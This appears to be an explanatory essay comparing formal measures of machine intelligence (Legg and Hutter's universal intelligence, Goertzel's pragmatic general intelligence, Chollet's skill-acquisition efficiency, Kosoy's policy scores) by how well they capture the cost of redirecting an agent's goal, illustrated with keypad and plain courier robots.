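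This defence works better for some parts of the retargeting cost than for others. Υ does not count the computation an agent uses or the engineering needed to alter its program from outside. But Legg and Hutter say that it does test how quickly an agent learns from past data. Trials used to find a goal usually reduce the agent's reward, so Υ at least partly measures them. However, the score combines them with every other gain and loss, as in the toy example.

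Legg and Hutter also argue that if understanding improves an agent's performance in some well-defined situation, then Υ is partly a measure of understanding. A defender of Υ can say the same about reading goals, since Υ includes environments where reading them earns more reward. This answers the claim that Υ ignores goal messages altogether, but it does not show that two agents with the same Υ use them equally well.

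The examples show that agents with equal scores can differ substantially in how hard they are to redirect. They do not show that agents with high scores are usually hard to redirect. An agent that was slow to find goals from reward would lose a lot of reward in many simple environments, so most agents with very high scores are probably quick to find simple goals. The copy of AIXI that stops responding is an artificial exception that nobody would build on purpose. No survey of real agents has yet compared their estimated Υ with how hard they are to redirect.

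Genewein and colleagues say they use the score to reason about what happens as the range of tasks grows, rather than literally. For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest limiting it to tasks of current and future human interest. One could exclude all other tasks, which would invalidate many proofs about AIXI, or just give them less weight. Many tasks that people care about begin with an instruction, so either change would probably make reading a stated goal count for more. The score would still be a single total, so an agent could offset poor reading with better performance on other tasks.

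## Intelligence measures that count goals or learning costs separately

Universal intelligence gives equal scores to two courier robots that differ only in whether they have a working keypad, because nobody uses the keypad during the test. Some other measures of intelligence represent goals separately in the formula, or count the resources an agent uses while learning. To compare these measures, suppose both robots search the 1,024 rooms in random order, without repeats, when they don't know the right one. The keypad robot also goes straight to any room whose number the dispatcher types, while the plain robot can't receive a number.

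### Goals beside observations and rewards

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a definition that fits people and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with specialisation in particular goals and environments. He restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). A goal is a function that assigns a reward to a history, and a goal-seeking agent receives goals as a separate kind of input. Leaving out the agent's operations on its own memory, its history is:

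$$a_1 o_1 g_1 r_1\, a_2 o_2 g_2 r_2 \dots$$

The new symbol g is the goal, which determines the reward r. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2018), Goertzel adds that symbols can stand for goals, as room numbers do on the keypad.

Pragmatic general intelligence is a weighted sum over environments, goals and periods of time:

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

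- ν(µ) is the weight of environment µ. It replaces Legg and Hutter's 2^(−K(µ)) and can be any probability distribution.
- γ(g, µ) is the weight of goal g in that environment.
- T is a period during which the agent has goal g, and |T| is its length.
- τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge that goal over a period of that length, and 0 if it does not.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect during T.

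This measure distinguishes the two robots, because the number now arrives as part of the test and only one of them can use it. The size of the difference depends on γ. Take the courier's building as the only environment, with a single period of 1,000 visits and a reward of 1 for each visit to the right room. Both robots know how likely each room is, and the plain robot tries the likeliest room first. The table also includes a third robot that can only drive to room 803:

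| Weight of room 803 as a goal | Keypad robot | Plain robot | Robot that only drives to 803 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024, the same as every other room | 1,000 | 489 | 1 |
| 99%, with the rest spread evenly | 1,000 | 995 | 990 |

With the second set of weights, a robot that nobody can redirect scores almost as well as one that accepts any room number. Neither row is more correct, since someone has to decide which goals matter and how much.

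The formula leaves out two things that matter for retargeting. It always supplies the goal, so it doesn't measure how the keypad robot would manage if the dispatcher forgot to type anything. It also has no term for the goal the agent had before T, so it can't measure whether some changes of goal are harder than others. And Π, like Υ, is a single total, so a good reader of goals and a poor one can get the same score.

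### Dividing by computation

Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the reward by the computing resources the agent used to earn it:

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q} \frac{\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Q combines processing time, memory and energy in one number, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount.

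This version accounts for more of the retargeting cost because it includes computation. But it does not divide by trials, so a failed visit affects the score only through the reward the robot misses. Suppose the keypad robot plans its routes carefully and uses 4 units of computation, while the plain robot uses 1. With all rooms equally likely, the keypad robot scores 1,000/4 = 250, while the plain robot scores 489 despite spending about half its visits in the wrong rooms.

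Goertzel also defines intellectual breadth, which shows how evenly an agent's success is spread over different situations. For each combination of environment, goal and period, one takes the agent's reward per unit of computation, multiplies it by the weights above, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares p:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

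If all rooms have equal weight and need the same computation, the keypad robot has a breadth of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and the robot that only drives to room 803 has a breadth of 0. The plain robot also has 10 bits, because it earns the same 489 on average whichever room is right. Breadth therefore shows whether a robot can change goals, but not whether it needs a message or hundreds of visits to do so. Goertzel intended breadth to be largely independent of how well an agent performs.

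### Skill relative to priors and experience

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires skill, relative to its priors (what it knows before starting a task) and its experience (what it goes through while learning the task). If two agents reach the same skill, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less experience counts as more intelligent.

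A typed room number fits most naturally under experience, since the robot receives it after the task has begun, while the ability to read the number is a prior. The definition then separates the two robots if experience is counted in visits, because the keypad robot needs none to find its room and the plain robot needs hundreds, but not if it is counted in bits of information about the goal, because both need exactly ten. A measure of retargeting has to count both visits and bits.

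If nobody types anything, the robots have the same experience and only their priors differ. A measure that counts everything an agent knows would then give the keypad robot a lower score because of knowledge it did not use, while a measure that counts only knowledge that helps with the current task would give both robots the same score.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) draws on Chollet to describe efficiency as how well a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy. It divides a player's actions into exploration, which reveals how a game works, and execution, which applies a strategy. In one preview game, an early competitor called StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Those clicks were all exploration, but they taught the agent about the controls, not the goal.

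The preview also recorded the minimum number of actions each level requires, which persistent players found by practising. Subtracting this minimum from a newcomer's count gives all the extra actions that come from not knowing the game, but doesn't show how many of them come from not knowing the goal.

### A test that can stop at any time

Legg and Hutter's definition adds up reward over an unlimited future, but an examiner has limited time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed practical tests for people, animals and machines of any ability or speed. Their "anytime" test adapts to the test-taker's ability. An examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

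Like Legg and Hutter, they direct the subject with rewards instead of explaining the task. The test therefore has no goal input, and the two robots would get the same score.

The time limit does penalize slow searching. Suppose the test uses only the courier's building and the score is the average reward per visit. A plain robot that makes 100 visits before time runs out would score 5% on average, because it usually hasn't found the room by then. A plain robot that searches the same way but drives fast enough to make 10,000 visits would score 95%. A keypad robot that knew its room would score 100% at either speed. A timed score therefore mixes how many visits the agent needs to find the goal with how fast it moves. Two of the four tests that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define take time into account.

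They also require environments to react immediately, which should make a goal easier to identify than when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. They give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do, so complicated reward rules may count for more.

Examiners can choose a narrower class of environments to measure a particular ability. For example, if actions affect the rewards but not the observations, the test measures how well an agent predicts sequences. Examiners could test retargeting the same way, with one class of environments that displays the goal and another that hides it. Comparing an agent's scores on the two would show how much it gains from being shown the goal.

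### Scoring a policy against a chosen goal

The measures so far mostly judge success by reward. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that an agent can be good at pursuing something else. A machine that fills the world with paperclips isn't unintelligent just because it makes few staples. The same problem arises in judging the keypad robot by reward whenever the typed number and the reward call for different behavior.

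The post suggests measuring how well an agent achieves things that help with almost any final goal, such as harnessing energy. This measure no longer depends on one objective, but a machine that nobody could redirect might score very well on it. A commenter proposes counting how many different goal states an agent can steer towards. The reply is that a paperclip maximiser as a whole steers towards only one kind of state, but if it divides into a "goal module" and the rest, the rest could steer towards many. The keypad robot divides in this way, but if an agent does not, it is hard to define, let alone measure, how many states it could reach with a different goal.

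Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has proposed scoring a policy against a given utility function U. Draw a policy π′ at random from some distribution ξ, and find the probability that it does at least as well as the agent's policy π. The score in bits is:

$$\text{score}(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\right]$$

Suppose a random policy picks one of the 1,024 rooms and drives there, and U is 1 for reaching room 212 and 0 otherwise. A robot that drives to 212 scores 10 bits, because only one random policy in 1,024 does as well. A robot that drives to 803 scores 0, because every policy does at least as well.

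While the keypad is blank, both robots follow the same policy, so they have the same score for every U. Their scores differ if the tester first types a room number and then scores them with the utility function for that room. With 212 typed, the keypad robot scores 10 bits for reaching 212, but with 803 typed it scores 0 on the same utility function. The formula doesn't count the trials needed to learn a policy unless U penalises them.

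The choice of ξ matters. *PreDCA*, a post about Kosoy's plan for aligning AI, uses the same probability to infer an agent's utility function from its policy:

$$\Pr[U] \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\right]}$$

Commenters there point out that if ξ picks every action at random, the formula favours a utility function that rewards only the exact actions the agent took, because a long sequence is almost impossible to match by luck. The robot's goal would then be to make exactly those turns. The proposed solution is a ξ that favours simple policies, so that a simple goal such as reaching room 212 explains the behaviour about as well and needs a shorter description.

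In another of Kosoy's proposals, the tester does not choose U. An agent has at least n bits of "goal-directed intelligence" if, for some utility function and some beliefs, every policy that does as well as the agent needs a description at least n bits longer than the utility function and beliefs together. A utility function contrived to reward whatever the agent does would not raise the score, because it is about as long as the policy. Kosoy notes that changing the reference machine alters this measure by at most a constant, which is not true of Υ. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's overview of this research, warns that a related measure might give low scores to very capable agents, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be short. A short planner that takes its goal as an input would be easy to redirect and might score low for the same reason.

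*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also defines a measure that can use either a known utility function or a set of possible ones, and tests it in small experiments. Measures that accept a known utility function could help check whether an agent's goal has changed. A tester would score the agent against the new goal before and after sending it a message, and a higher score afterward would be evidence that the agent had adopted that goal.

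### What a measure of retargeting would have to report

None of these measures compares the same agent with its goal told and its goal hidden, and none starts from the goal it was pursuing before. A measure of retargeting would need both. The tester could let an agent settle on a goal g and then switch to another goal, g′, in two separate runs:

- In the told run, the agent receives a message about g′ and gets no reward for achieving it. The tester keeps score privately, so a fast searcher cannot pass for an agent that understood the message.
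- In the hidden run, the agent receives rewards for g′ and no message.

The results for a change from room 803 to room 212, averaged over search orders, would be:

| Result after the change | Keypad robot | Plain robot |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the right room, out of 1,000, goal told | 1,000 | about 1 |
| Visits to the right room, out of 1,000, goal hidden | about 488 | about 488 |
| Shortest message that redirects the robot | 10 bits | no message works |
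| Wrong visits before it settles on the new room, goal told | 0 | it never settles |
| Wrong visits before it settles on the new room, goal hidden | 512 | 512 |

The robots' hidden runs are identical, as expected from their equal Υ scores, and only their told runs differ. The tester should also record reward labels, computation and any retraining, since an agent can reduce the number of trials it needs by using more of these. The tester should also report what it took to prepare the agent to read messages, though this preparation happens only once.

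The starting goal matters because a change can be much harder in one direction than the other. A robot that always drives to room 803 may never discover that room 212 has begun to give twice as much reward. If room 212 then stops giving reward, a robot that had been going there gets nothing on its next visit and can return to 803 at once if it remembers that room. With 1,024 rooms as goals, there are 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 possible changes, counting each direction separately, so a tester would have to test only a sample.

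### The objection that these choices are arbitrary

Legg and Hutter wanted a general measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines. A retargeting test requires a list of goals, a weight for each, a language for the messages and a standard for deciding when the agent has settled. An agent could fail the run in which it is told the goal because it had never learned the language the tester used. This problem led Legg and Hutter to rely on rewards.

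The usual reply is that Υ also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, and some reference machines give almost any agent a score close to the maximum. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects a retargeting measure only because it involves choices. But those choices can still be a problem, and some affect the results more than others.

If the agent can read general-purpose programs, the message language has a limited effect, because translating a goal from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the goal is. For a room number, though, this addition could easily be larger than the ten bits in the message. The effect of the weights on goals has no comparable limit. In the building example, changing the weights raised the plain robot's score from 489 to 995 without changing the robot.

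Testers can avoid part of the problem by publishing the results for each change of goal, so that users can apply weights that suit their own work. They could also report the different learning costs separately. Goertzel suggests this for computing resources, treating time, memory and energy as objectives to balance against success. One agent is then clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. By this standard, the keypad robot in the table above is better than the plain robot. Neither agent is clearly better if one reads messages well but searches slowly and the other searches quickly but cannot read. The choice then depends on whether the user expects to be able to state the goal.
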